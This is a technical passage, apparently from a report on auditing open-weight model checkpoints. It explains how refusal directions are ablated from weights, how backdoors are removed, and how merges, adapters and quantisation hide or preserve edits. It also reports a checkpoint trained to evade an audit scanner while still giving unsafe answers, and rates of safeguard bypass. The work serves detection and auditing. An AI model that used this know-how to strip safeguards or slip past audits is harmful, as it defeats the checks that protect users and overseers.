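Removing r₁ first leaves the input (0, 1) unchanged, with no component along r₁. Removing r₂ next gives (−0.5, 0.5), which has a component of −0.5 along r₁, because the second step subtracts a multiple of r₂, and r₂ has a component along r₁. Removing them in the opposite order brings back part of r₂ instead.

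If W writes about equally in all directions, the component that returns along r₁ is |c|√(1 − c²) times the usual size. This reaches its maximum of one half when the two directions are 45 degrees apart, and is under 2% for two random directions in a stream with 4,000 entries. The old behaviour does not necessarily return with the component. In the example, the original matrix wrote along r₁ in response to the first entry of the input, while the twice-edited matrix does so in response to the second entry.

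An editor can avoid the problem by removing both directions at once with the formula I − RRᵀ given earlier. If the editor removes them separately and they are not perpendicular, only the second is removed exactly, so a search for shared null directions would miss the first. The weight difference still shows both, because for every writing matrix its columns lie in the plane spanned by the two directions.

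### Removing a backdoor and keeping refusal

An ablation can also disturb a behaviour that nobody meant to change. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, used weight orthogonalisation to repair backdoored models whose triggers they knew. They estimated a backdoor direction b from answers with and without the trigger, then removed that direction. In Gemma 3 4B, plain removal cut the success rate of a backdoor that made the model answer with an insult to 5.5%, but the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose by 14 percentage points.

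The backdoor direction overlapped with directions that control refusal. If r is one of these, plain removal changes what the matrix writes along it:

rᵀ(W − b bᵀW) = rᵀW − (rᵀb) bᵀW

Kim and colleagues collect several refusal directions in a matrix R and subtract along a different vector:

u = b − RRᵀb

W' = W − u bᵀW / ‖u‖²

The new matrix writes nothing along b because bᵀu = ‖u‖², and it writes along the refusal directions exactly as before because Rᵀu = 0. For example, with b = (1, 1)/√2, a single refusal direction (1, 0) and W the identity, the result is [[1, 0], [−1, 0]]. Its rows sum to zero, so it writes nothing along b, and its first row is unchanged, so it writes the same amount along the refusal direction.

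The edit must be 1/‖u‖ times as large as plain removal. This factor is √2 here and grows without limit as b approaches the refusal directions, which helps explain why backdoors that make a model refuse ordinary requests were the hardest to remove. One of them still worked 15.5% of the time in Qwen3 4B.

The equations also cover only one matrix at a time. Edits to early layers change the activations that later layers receive, so refusal can drift even when every matrix satisfies both conditions. Kim and colleagues therefore edited the layers in order and fitted a small correction after each. For the insult backdoor, preserving four refusal directions this way reduced the rise in harmful answers from 14 points to 5.8, compared with 11.6 when only one was preserved. Across six backdoors, the average success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. The method requires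 the trigger but not a clean original. If an auditor finds writing matrices with a missing direction, a repair of this kind may be the cause.

### Merges

Averaging is easier to analyse than repeated removal. If a merge gives an ablated copy a share λ and the original the rest, the result is

(1 − λ)W + λ(W − r rᵀW) = W − λ r rᵀW

which is a partial removal of strength λ. An equal merge halves the component along r, but it doesn't necessarily halve the number of refusals. The partial edit that Glass and colleagues made to Qwen3, for example, removed most of its refusals. If both parents lack the same direction, the merge lacks it too. If they lack different directions, an equal merge has half of each removal and usually no exact zero.

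Another way to merge models, called task arithmetic, adds weight differences together. If fine-tuning changes the original weights W to W + D, adding the ablation −r rᵀW gives W + D − r rᵀW, whose component along r is rᵀD. This removes everything the original model wrote along r but keeps what fine-tuning added there. Subtracting the same ablation from the original weights gives W + r rᵀW, which doubles their component along r. A published weight difference can therefore remove a behaviour or strengthen it, depending on whether someone adds or subtracts it.

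Some methods discard part of each weight difference before merging. DARE, for instance, deletes entries at random and scales up the rest. If it deletes 90% of the entries in a rank-one edit whose entries are similar in size, and multiplies the rest by ten, the largest singular value accounts for only about 10% of the sum of the squared singular values, instead of all of it. In a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, the largest singular value would still be about ten times the second largest, so an auditor should look for that gap, as with quantised copies.

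### Adapters

Suppose somebody trains an adapter BA on the original model and later adds it to an ablated copy W'. Since rᵀW' = 0,

rᵀ(W' + BA) = rᵀBA

so the combination can write along r again. With r = (0.6, 0.8), B the column (1, 2) and A the row (1, 0), it writes 2.2 along r for every unit of the first input entry. This comes entirely from the adapter, and the deleted row rᵀW stays lost. Adding the adapter first and ablating afterwards would leave nothing along r. Adapters that change only reading matrices leave the zero in place in either order, though they can still change behaviour.

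An ablation is a rank-one adapter, with B = −r and A = rᵀW. A release could therefore consist of the publisher's original weights, with a valid signature, and a small separate file containing the edit. The auditor has to examine the model as users will load it, with the adapter applied.

Whether two trained behaviours combine well has to be tested by experiment. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for three writing styles: laboured analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They tested every combination on three models with up to about seven billion parameters. Adding the adapters' weight changes together produced the requested styles 78.2% of the time, and a refined merging method raised this to 79.9%. The rates for five existing steering methods were between 12.9% and 30.3%.

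One reason is that adding vectors ignores interactions. Imagine two layers that each multiply their input by 1, and two adapters that raise these factors to 1 + s₁ and 1 + s₂. The merged model computes

(1 + s₁)(1 + s₂) = 1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂

Adding the two separate effects gives only 1 + s₁ + s₂. With both strengths at 0.5, that sum is 2, while the combined edits give 2.25. Unlike an adapter's effect, a fixed vector also can't vary with the prompt.

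Kunda and colleagues used this relation to derive steering vectors from the adapters. They calculated how each activation changes as an adapter's strength rises from zero and averaged the result over many prompts. These vectors reached 46.4%, better than the other steering methods but well below the merges. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of merging, because the merged adapters acted in every layer and the vectors in only one. The percentages are also averages that include tests of single styles, so they don't isolate how well the styles combine. Some merges did much worse than others. TIES, for example, which drops small entries and resolves sign conflicts, reached 60.9%.

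### Quantising an edited model

By the earlier estimate, a 4-bit copy with errors a tenth the size of the weights keeps most of a full ablation, though not its exact zero. This may seem too optimistic, because the edit changes each weight so little. In a matrix with 4,000 rows, ablation changes a typical weight by about 1.6% of its size, while the levels in such a copy are about 35% of that size apart. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that when a change is smaller than half the gap between levels, the old and new values often round to the same level.

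Rounding erases a small edit to most individual weights, but the total effect can still survive. Suppose the rounding levels are 0.1 apart and an edit subtracts 0.02 from each weight. A weight of 0.23 rounds to 0.2 both before and after the edit. A weight of 0.26 rounds to 0.3 before the edit, but the edit lowers it to 0.24, which rounds to 0.2. About one weight in five crosses a boundary like this and moves by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) gives this as the reason that small changes spread over many weights normally survive coarse rounding.

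The argument assumes that the weights can lie anywhere between quantisation levels. In a file that is already quantised, every weight starts exactly on a level, so if somebody edits the file and saves it at the same precision, rounding can undo a small change. For example, subtracting 0.02 from 0.2 gives 0.18, which rounds back to 0.2.

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) describes an abliterated version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt in which this may have happened. The maker of this version removed the refusal direction from matrices that read the residual stream, then measured how much of the removal survived in the saved file. In most kinds of matrix, 92% to 100% survived, but in 28 matrices stored in a 4-bit format, 52% did.

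Training can also produce changes that rounding erases. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantising a model trained to forget certain text could bring much of the text back. Yuan and Yuan traced a large part of the problem to how some training programs store weights. In a common 16-bit format, rounding discards training updates that are too small compared with the weight, and 83% to 95% of the weights never changed. The changes were concentrated in weights near zero, which some 4-bit formats round to zero. When they changed only the rounding during training, a score for word-for-word recall after 4-bit quantisation fell from 30.2 to 0.09.

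Saving weights at 16 bits can erase a very small update. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), researchers retrained a model to regain Perl programming ability that had been removed. With very small training steps, 81% of the gain disappeared in the 16-bit version, although that test also changed the precision of the calculations. A full ablation is more likely to survive because it typically changes weights by 1.6%, while neighboring values in the format are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. Some trained edits also survive storage at lower precision. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), storing an edited model in 8 bits lowered its main forgetting score only from 0.770 to 0.762.

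Quantisation can change how often a model refuses, even if the model hasn't been edited. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites a comparison in which several formats shifted refusal rates by up to 57 points, while one popular 4-bit format never shifted them by more than 3. An auditor who suspects that a quantised model has been edited should therefore compare it with the original model quantised in the same way.

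### Many fact edits in a row

Fact edits interfere when their keys overlap. In the earlier ROME example, the first edit produced W' = [[0, 0], [3, 1]], which sends the key (1, 0) to (0, 3). Suppose a second edit must send (1, 1) to (2, 4), with C again the identity. The matrix currently sends it to (0, 4), and the update gives

W″ = [[1, 1], [3, 1]]

The second fact is now right, but the first key gives (1, 3), because it received half of the second change. Over many edits these errors accumulate. *BetaEdit* (2026) argues that when each update ignores the previous ones, their overlapping parts add up until the total change damages the model's general abilities. Including earlier keys when calculating each update reduces this. In the example, the matrix [[0, 2], [3, 1]] gets both facts right.

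*CACHE-UK* (Lakra and Feng, 2026) tested sequential edits about British companies on a 4-bit model with three billion parameters. Four established methods almost always produced the new answer to the original question, but only 12% to 22% of the time when the question was reworded. Lakra and Feng's own method reached 28% on reworded questions. They attribute the failures to 4-bit rounding, which they say can erase small edits. But the edits did register, because they almost always worked on the original questions, and without a full-precision comparison it is unclear how much of the failure rounding caused. The results also come from a single run.

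Fact edits and ablations can also interfere with each other. A ROME edit made after an ablation may write along the ablated direction r if the new value has a component along r. An ablation made after the edit removes that component and may weaken the new fact.

### Mixing different kinds of change

Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 417 combinations of fact editing, compression and unlearning, mostly on Llama-3 8B. They scored each pair in both orders, then reported the error in the better order and the difference in error between the two orders. The table converts these figures into the share of fact edits that succeeded.

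| Fact edit | Combined with | Better order | Worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 4-bit quantisation (AWQ) | 93% | 92% |
| MEMIT | 4-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 84% | 81% |
| LoRA | 4-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 58% | 21% |
| MEMIT | Deleting a quarter of the weights (Wanda) | 95% | 71% |
| MEMIT | Unlearning by altering activations (RMU) | 97% | 96% |
| LoRA | Unlearning by gradient ascent | 100% | 0% |

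No single order was best. Editing before quantisation generally worked better with GPTQ, and editing afterwards with AWQ. General benchmarks did not show the differences. When MEMIT was combined with Wanda, both orders scored the same to two decimal places on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but edit success differed by 24 points.

The study didn't include ablation, so its percentages are weak evidence about abliterated models. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026), a later paper, begins to explain the effects of order. It relates which order works better for two compression methods to how strongly each one compresses the model.

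### A checkpoint with several ancestors

An auditor who knows which models a release was built from can start by comparing the files matrix by matrix. Ko did this for an abliterated Qwen model whose maker had taken 144 matrices from one release and inserted them into a quantised copy from another. Hashes showed that exactly those 144 matrices, all of which write to the residual stream, differed from the quantised copy. But 89 of them had also changed precision, so subtracting the original weights would mix the edit with rounding differences. Ko notes that fine-tuning only those matrices would produce the same pattern of matching and differing hashes.

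A merge does not keep its components separate. If an auditor has both parents, A and B, and suspects that the merge is a simple weighted average, they can estimate λ from the matrices and subtract (1 − λ)A + λB from each merged matrix. Any difference larger than rounding error means that the weights were changed after the merge, or that the merge used another method or another parent.

With only the original, the auditor sees all the parents' changes at once. Suppose a merge averages k models, of which one is an ablated copy of the original and the others are independent fine-tunes that changed the weights about as much as those in the refusal experiment did. For a square matrix with 4,000 rows, the earlier estimate becomes

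1 / (1 + 0.29(k − 1))

so the edit accounts for about 78% of the squared difference with two parents, 53% with four and 28% with ten. The removal itself weakens to a tenth with ten parents, which may have little effect on refusals. These are estimates, and tests on real merges are scarce. Only some of the 37 benign checkpoints in Hurtado's audit were merges.

The choice of reference can reverse the apparent direction of the change. A merge of an original model and its ablated copy differs from the original by −λ r rᵀW, which is a removal. It differs from the ablated parent by (1 − λ) r rᵀW, which looks like strengthened refusal. If the auditor subtracts the correctly weighted average of both parents, the difference is zero, although the merge still contains part of the ablation. The auditor therefore has to check each parent for edits as well.

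## What behavioural tests show about an edited model

An auditor who can't isolate an edit in a checkpoint's weights can still compare the checkpoint's answers with those of the original model. Users see these answers, and the auditor can compare them without guessing how the edit was made. But a test covers only the prompts in it, and an edit meant to change refusals can also change answers to prompts that neither model would refuse.

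### Why an edit affects more than its target

A refusal direction computed from averages also reflects unintended differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a stream has two entries, the first representing formal language and the second refusal, and the harmful prompts happened to be more formal. The computed direction might then be r = (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Ablating it turns a purely formal activation, (1, 0), into (0.64, −0.48). The activation loses about a third of its formality, and its refusal entry falls from 0 to −0.48. The edit also leaves some refusal, since (0, 1) becomes (−0.48, 0.36).

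Matching the harmless prompts more closely to the harmful ones should help, but it may also weaken the refusal direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites one experiment in which harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones produced no working refusal direction.

Removing even a perfectly estimated refusal direction can have side effects, because the model may use that direction for more than refusing. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector for a concept such as bread to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked it whether it detected an injected thought. The original model reported one in 10.8% of these trials, and never when nothing had been added. After the researchers removed the refusal direction, it reported one in 63.8% of trials with an added vector and 7.3% of trials without. They had suspected that training teaches chat models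 to deny having thoughts, and that this denial depends on refusal. Fine-tuning the model to affirm that it has thoughts also raised the detection rate, which supports their explanation. An auditor checking an abliterated model for damage would be unlikely to test for this change.

### Stock-market decisions

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* looked for side effects in a task unrelated to refusal. Its author, Aleksander Fafuła, tested two mixture-of-experts models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, and an abliterated version of each. All four played the research director of an investment fund. For each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and each of 18 weeks, every model read the same analysts' briefs and the same debate. It then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall, stated its confidence, and wrote a sentence arguing against its own decision. Each decision was sampled five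 times, giving 21,600 decisions in total.

Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, and no model showed any skill at forecasting them. This makes them suitable for the test, because any consistent difference between two models given the same evidence must then come from their inclinations.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
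| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

Both families showed more optimism, longer self-criticism and fewer words of doubt. Confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, so an auditor could not have predicted the change in one from the change in the other. Rising prices don't explain the optimism, since the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

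The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, and Fafuła concludes that the differences are pure side effects. Removing a direction would have changed nothing if the originals had no component along it on these prompts. So if the edits were ordinary ablations, the originals were using that direction while answering normally, perhaps for a more general kind of caution.

Both abliterated models came from the same editor. This makes the two families easier to compare, but the shared effects could be peculiar to that editor's procedure, which is not fully public. Testing abliterated versions by other people would help to settle this. The study also had no control model with an unrelated direction removed, so it can't separate the effect of losing refusal from the effect of any edit of similar size. Fafuła preregistered three predictions, and only the one about optimism held up as planned.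 The second, that abliterated models would state low confidence less often, failed because all four models almost never stated it. The third concerned words of doubt, but Fafuła chose the list of such words only after the run. The results also come from just one task, in Polish.

Differences in quantisation may distort such comparisons. A pilot for the same study, which used a pair of models quantised with different software, suggested that abliteration removes doubt. With unquantised models, Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly instead.

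### Mathematics and other abilities

Editing can also make a model less capable. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (December 2025), Richard Young tested editing software on 16 models but measured changes in benchmark scores on only three, with three edited versions of each. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed the most, ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. Both extremes came from edited versions of Yi-1.5-9B, which solved 70.9% of the problems before editing. Scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, changed by at most 1.6 points.

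The standard error on GSM8K was about 1.3 points, so noise could explain the gain but not the large loss. Seven of the nine edited versions stayed within 1.6 points of their originals on GSM8K too. Young suggests that mathematics and refusal may share parts of the model. The Yi version whose GSM8K score did not fall is evidence against a close link, unless that version also kept more of its refusal behaviour. However, Young reports refusal rates for only one of the three methods.

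Mathematics scores could also fall simply because the answers take many steps. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it solves about 90% of problems. If an edit lowers that per-step accuracy to 97%, it solves about 74%. The same edit would lower accuracy on one-step questions by only two points.

An edit does not always harm mathematical ability first, though. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) abliterated a military model at many strengths. GSM8K scores did not change significantly at any strength, while TruthfulQA scores fell by up to 21.8% of their original value. In an abliterated Gemma 3 12B, the worst loss was 27.8%, on a set of very hard science questions. An auditor therefore can't rely on any single benchmark as a warning.

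Stronger edits did more damage to the military model. A version that answered 69.5% of a set of sensitive questions written by veterans lost an average of 2% on other military tasks, and one that answered 93% lost 14%.

### How edited models can score like their originals

Much of the evidence suggests that editing has little effect on benchmark scores. Arditi and colleagues found average losses below 1% on standard benchmarks. Young's later and larger study, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared 42 edited models with their originals on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and programming. Average scores changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points, and many of the differences were within noise.

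These results do not rule out real side effects, partly because an average can hide a large change on one test. One of the 42 edited models, an OLMo 2 model, lost 13.2 points on a programming test, although no model's average fell by more than 4.2 points. The study also includes edits that Young corrected for the normalisation of outputs, and the average scores of two models edited this way fell by 8.1 and 21.4 points.

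The result also depends on the prompts, because ablation changes a matrix's output only when the original output has a component along r. In the running example, where W is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, the input (8, −3) gives (8, −6) before and after the edit. A test using only multiples of that input would find no difference, however long it was. If a benchmark's questions produce little activation along the refusal direction, its score will hardly change.

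*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) shows the contrast within one model. After abliteration, scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and an instruction-following test changed by at most one point. TruthfulQA fell by 7.1 points, refusals of safe prompts dropped to zero, and the share of summaries that toned down their source fell from 12.3% to 3.7%. Young's 42 models also changed on prompts near the edit's target, with 41 refusing significantly fewer harmless prompts than their originals.

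More careful editing may not avoid the loss on TruthfulQA. The forum post *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation* compared a crude abliteration of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with one whose direction had passed several checks. The crude version lost 7.0 points and the careful one 6.2. This is one run on one model, but the result contradicts the post's prediction that careful editing would avoid the loss.

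A benchmark also can't detect a change in how a model answers questions that have no right answer. For example, a model edited to be more optimistic about share prices does no worse on multiple-choice chemistry questions.

Editors often judge their work by KL divergence, a measure of how far the edited model's probabilities Q are from the original's P:

KL = Σ P log(P/Q)

The divergence between an edited model and the original is usually computed for the first token of the answer to harmless prompts. Across 56 modified models, Young found no correlation between this first-token divergence and the change in benchmark scores (−0.03). The abliterated Gemma 3 12B that lost 27.8% on hard science questions had a divergence of only 0.10. Divergence measured over whole answers correlated more strongly with the change in scores (−0.48).

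An edit can change a model's answer even when the divergence is tiny. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49%, and the edit swaps the two. This reverses the model's preferred answer, but the divergence is only about 0.0008.

If two models give matching answers to each of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a collection, an auditor can be 95% confident that they differ on less than about 0.3% of that collection. This limit does not apply to other kinds of prompts.

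### Refusals in models that reason first

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, which complicates even a direct test of refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) tested four open models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, generating five chains of thought per prompt and five final answers per chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed much more often than answers that followed different chains, so whether a model refused depended at least partly on the reasoning it had written and was not fully settled beforehand.

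In one of the models, the first sentence of its chain of thought often determined whether it refused or complied on prompts that could go either way. Some openings consistently led to refusal and others to compliance, even when they meant nearly the same thing. In another model, the outcome emerged more gradually.

A test that collects one answer per prompt records the result of only one reasoning chain. If a model refuses a prompt after 60% of its reasoning chains, two runs of the test on the same unedited model will give different results for that prompt 48% of the time. An auditor should sample several answers to each prompt before attributing such a difference to an edit.

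Scoring only the final answer can also miss harmful content. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a classifier that was given the answer without the reasoning, which is common in such tests. A refusal then counts as safe even if the chain of thought before it already contains what the user asked for, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read that chain. The study did not measure how often this happens.

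Ablating a refusal direction made all four reasoning models comply more, but the effect was less reliable than in models that don't reason. Most scores on harmless reasoning tests also fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. In one setup, about 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs never reached a final answer, and some reasoning chains looped or turned into gibberish. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave these outputs a compliance score of zero to avoid exaggerating the effect of ablation, but in a safety audit the same rule would count a broken model as safe.

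Edits can also make simple refusal counts less trustworthy. In Young's later study, a search for stock refusal phrases agreed fairly well with a language-model judge on unedited models (kappa 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On the larger edited models, kappa fell to 0.40, partly because edited models often comply and then add a disclaimer, which a phrase search counts as a refusal. Nobody had labelled the answers by hand, so it is unclear which method was right more often.

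### The same answer from a different computation

An edited model may work differently inside from its original even if the two give identical answers on a good test. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give a reason to suspect this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They showed a Llama model ten English words with Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. In a second version of the prompt, they shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then tried to restore the right answer by changing one activation. They did the same with a Qwen model that had to put verbs into the past tense.

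One method added a steering vector built from correct prompts. Another copied in the activation the model produced at the same point when it read the correct prompt. If steering worked by recreating this natural activation, copying it in should work too. The table gives each method's effect as a share of the gain from copying in the natural activations at that layer and every later layer.

| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
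|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, full size | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural activation copied in | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The full-size vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. It produced the right answer by pushing the model far from its state when given the correct prompt.

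The experiment covers two settings, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there, and it changes activations while the model runs rather than its weights. It can't show how often edited checkpoints differ internally from models with the same scores. But one clear counterexample shows that the same answers can come from different computations, so an auditor should not present equal scores as evidence that nobody changed the weights.

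Behavioural tests can sometimes expose such a difference if they change the task around the answer. Shih and colleagues kept the task but assigned new labels to the answers. The unedited models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones. In another experiment, they trained models to track a position through a series of moves, then changed the stored position inside the model. The next answer usually followed from the changed position, and when they swapped the next move, the answer changed to match. This edit had altered something the model went on to use, rather than just pushing it towards one answer. An auditor may therefore learn more from a follow-up question that depends on the first answer than from another question of the same kind.

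Similar internals don't guarantee similar behaviour either: Messenger's scanner passed a fine-tuned model that complied with nearly all harmful requests.

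## What an audit can claim about a release and its derivatives

An auditor tests one file, but people often use the results to judge another, such as a fine-tuned or compressed version of the tested model. They may also read too much into a clean result. Two plausible arguments lead to these mistakes, and their flaws become clear when each premise is stated.

### From a release to its derivatives

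The first argument extends an audit of a release to a model made from it:

1. An auditor tested a release, and it met some standard, such as refusing nearly all harmful requests.
2. The derivative's weights differ only slightly from the release's.
3. A small change in weights causes only a small change in behaviour.
4. So the derivative meets the standard too, or very nearly.

The third premise is false because a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behavior. In a matrix with 4,000 rows, full ablation changes a typical weight by about 1.6% of its size. When Arditi and colleagues ablated refusal in Llama-3 8B, whose matrices are about that size, refusals fell from 95% to 1%. Larger changes don't always have larger effects. A 4-bit copy with rounding errors a tenth the size of the weights is about six times as far from the release as an abliterated copy, but it may still refuse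 almost everything the release refuses.

The size of a weight difference is misleading because it adds up changes over every output direction, while a behaviour may depend on very few. Ablating one direction deletes everything the matrix writes along it. If a change of the same total size were spread evenly over 4,000 directions, what the matrix writes along each of them would change by about 1.6%.

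Cheap training can have equally large effects. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that used low-rank adaptation to remove most of a 70-billion-parameter model's safeguards for less than $200.

A model's scores vary continuously with its weights, so some weight changes are too small to matter. But a guarantee based on this would cover hardly any real derivative. Suppose each of 32 layers can enlarge a disturbance by at most 20%. In the worst case, the disturbance grows by a factor of 1.2³², or about 340, so it must start below 0.003% to end below 1%. Most disturbances grow far less, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

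A finding that a release can't do something carries over to abliterated copies better than a finding that it refuses to. Ablation only deletes, so if the release never learned how to do something, an abliterated copy probably can't do it either. Because refusals hide ability, an auditor has to remove them before reporting that a model can't do something. Even then, the finding extends to abliterated copies but not to fine-tunes or merges, which can add knowledge.

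The obvious fix is to drop the third premise, run the tests on the derivative, and rerun them after any further training. This usually takes much less work than the original audit because the tests already exist.

### From a clean scan to an unedited checkpoint

The second argument is shorter:

1. If someone had edited this checkpoint, the scan would have flagged it.
2. The scan did not flag it.
3. So nobody edited it.

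The logic is fine, but the first premise combines three assumptions, about the method, the reference and the adversary.

An audit can support a claim about an edit only if its method responds to that kind of edit. Hurtado's audit looks for missing refusals, so its 90% detection rate on unfamiliar model families does not apply to planted facts. Messenger lists bias and deception among the problems outside that scanner's scope. Auditors who report "no edits found" without naming the kinds of edit they checked for are therefore claiming more than either tool can support.

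A method that compares two checkpoints must use the real original as its reference. In the extreme case, where a checkpoint is compared with itself, the weight difference is zero and Hurtado's activation ratio is exactly 1, whatever anyone did to the file. The reference should therefore come from the publisher with a signed hash.

Finally, a clean result is reliable only if nobody prepared the checkpoint to pass the audit. Hurtado trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters against the audit until both signals looked benign, with a weight energy of 0.29 and an activation ratio of 1.82. The model still gave unsafe answers to all 20 held-out harmful prompts, and its MMLU score was 0.58, compared with 0.59 for the original. Because this was a single small model, the result shows that evasion is possible but not how hard it would be on a large one. None of six ordinary fine-tunes evaded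 the weight signal by accident. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence when the uploader may have tried to evade the audit.

We can put rough numbers on what a clean result is worth. Suppose that someone has removed refusal from 1% of checkpoints like the one under test, and that the scan detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 11% of the rest. After a clean result, the chance that the checkpoint is edited falls from 1% to

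0.01 × 0.10 / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.89) ≈ 0.11%

If half of all edits are of kinds that the scan flags no more often than benign files, the chance falls only to about 0.56%. If every editor has trained against the scan, the chance stays at about 1%, the same as before the scan.

If a file's hash matches the publisher's signed hash, the auditor can say the file is the publisher's release without making assumptions about kinds of edit. Without a match, the auditor can still make a narrower claim than "unedited", one that the evidence supports and a reader can check. The claim is that a file with a given hash showed no sign of refusal removal when compared with the publisher's signed release, using a method that misses roughly one such edit in ten when nobody is trying to evade it.

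### Testing edited versions before release

Hurtado notes that uncensored versions of major open-weight models appear within days of the originals. A developer about to publish weights therefore knows that both kinds of model will circulate, and refusal tests on the original cover only one of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends that developers evaluate a model's potential for harm before release. For open weights, that seems hard to do properly without testing a version that doesn't refuse.

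Researchers have run such tests on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only in a limited way because of its hacking ability. According to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance. On a second set of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview scored 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor scored zero.

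The safeguards did little to limit this ability. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, with the safeguards removed, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200.

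Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this conclusion. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published its own assessment twelve days earlier and, as Fasano and colleagues note, also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk and had not intended the model to more than double its predecessor's exploit score. It still released them, so a developer may learn of a risk through testing and publish the model anyway.

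Harm is harder to establish. In October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Lambert's view that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is only weak evidence, because a month is a short time and an attacker who runs a model on private hardware has no reason to reveal which one it was.

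Developers can also compare training methods by how well their safeguards survive an edit. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) does this for safety pretraining, which builds safeguards into a model's original training data instead of adding them afterwards, as is usual. The researchers used a series of checkpoints of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, with different safety components, and included some widely used open models for comparison. They tested 20 systems, original and abliterated, on 100 prompts each, balanced between harmful and harmless. Several automated judges classified the answers as refusals or non-refusals, and the researchers checked these classifications against a small set of human-labelled answers.

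This is a good design for a developer to copy, because it shows which component of the training is responsible for any safeguard that survives. But with only about 50 harmful prompts, a measured refusal rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%, so the test can only distinguish components whose effects on refusal differ a lot.

The study ablates activations while the model runs. Where the conditions for an exact compiled edit hold, evaluators can get the same answers from the hooked model as from an abliterated checkpoint, without creating an edited file that someone could leak.

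Evaluators should try more than one kind of edit. If a single attempt fails to remove the model's refusals, it may have been done badly, and people who download the model will make many more attempts.

### The case for safeguards that people can remove

One reason to build a safeguard that a few minutes of editing can disable is that most people who run an original model don't want to edit it. A company that uses an open model for customer service, for example, benefits from the refusals as they are. Refusals do have an effect when they are left in place. In Sokhansanj's tests, unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and 20 modified ones with 80.0%.

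A second answer is that safeguards hinder people who do want harmful answers. This was more convincing a few years ago. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, as saying that removing safeguards once required a senior data scientist but now requires only a $400 laptop. 10a Labs counted about 89 new uncensored originals a month before Heretic, an automated tool, appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Many users don't need the tool because they can download a model that someone else has edited. Safeguards still stop people who are merely curious or impulsive, but an auditor shouldn't count them as protection against people who plan to cause harm.

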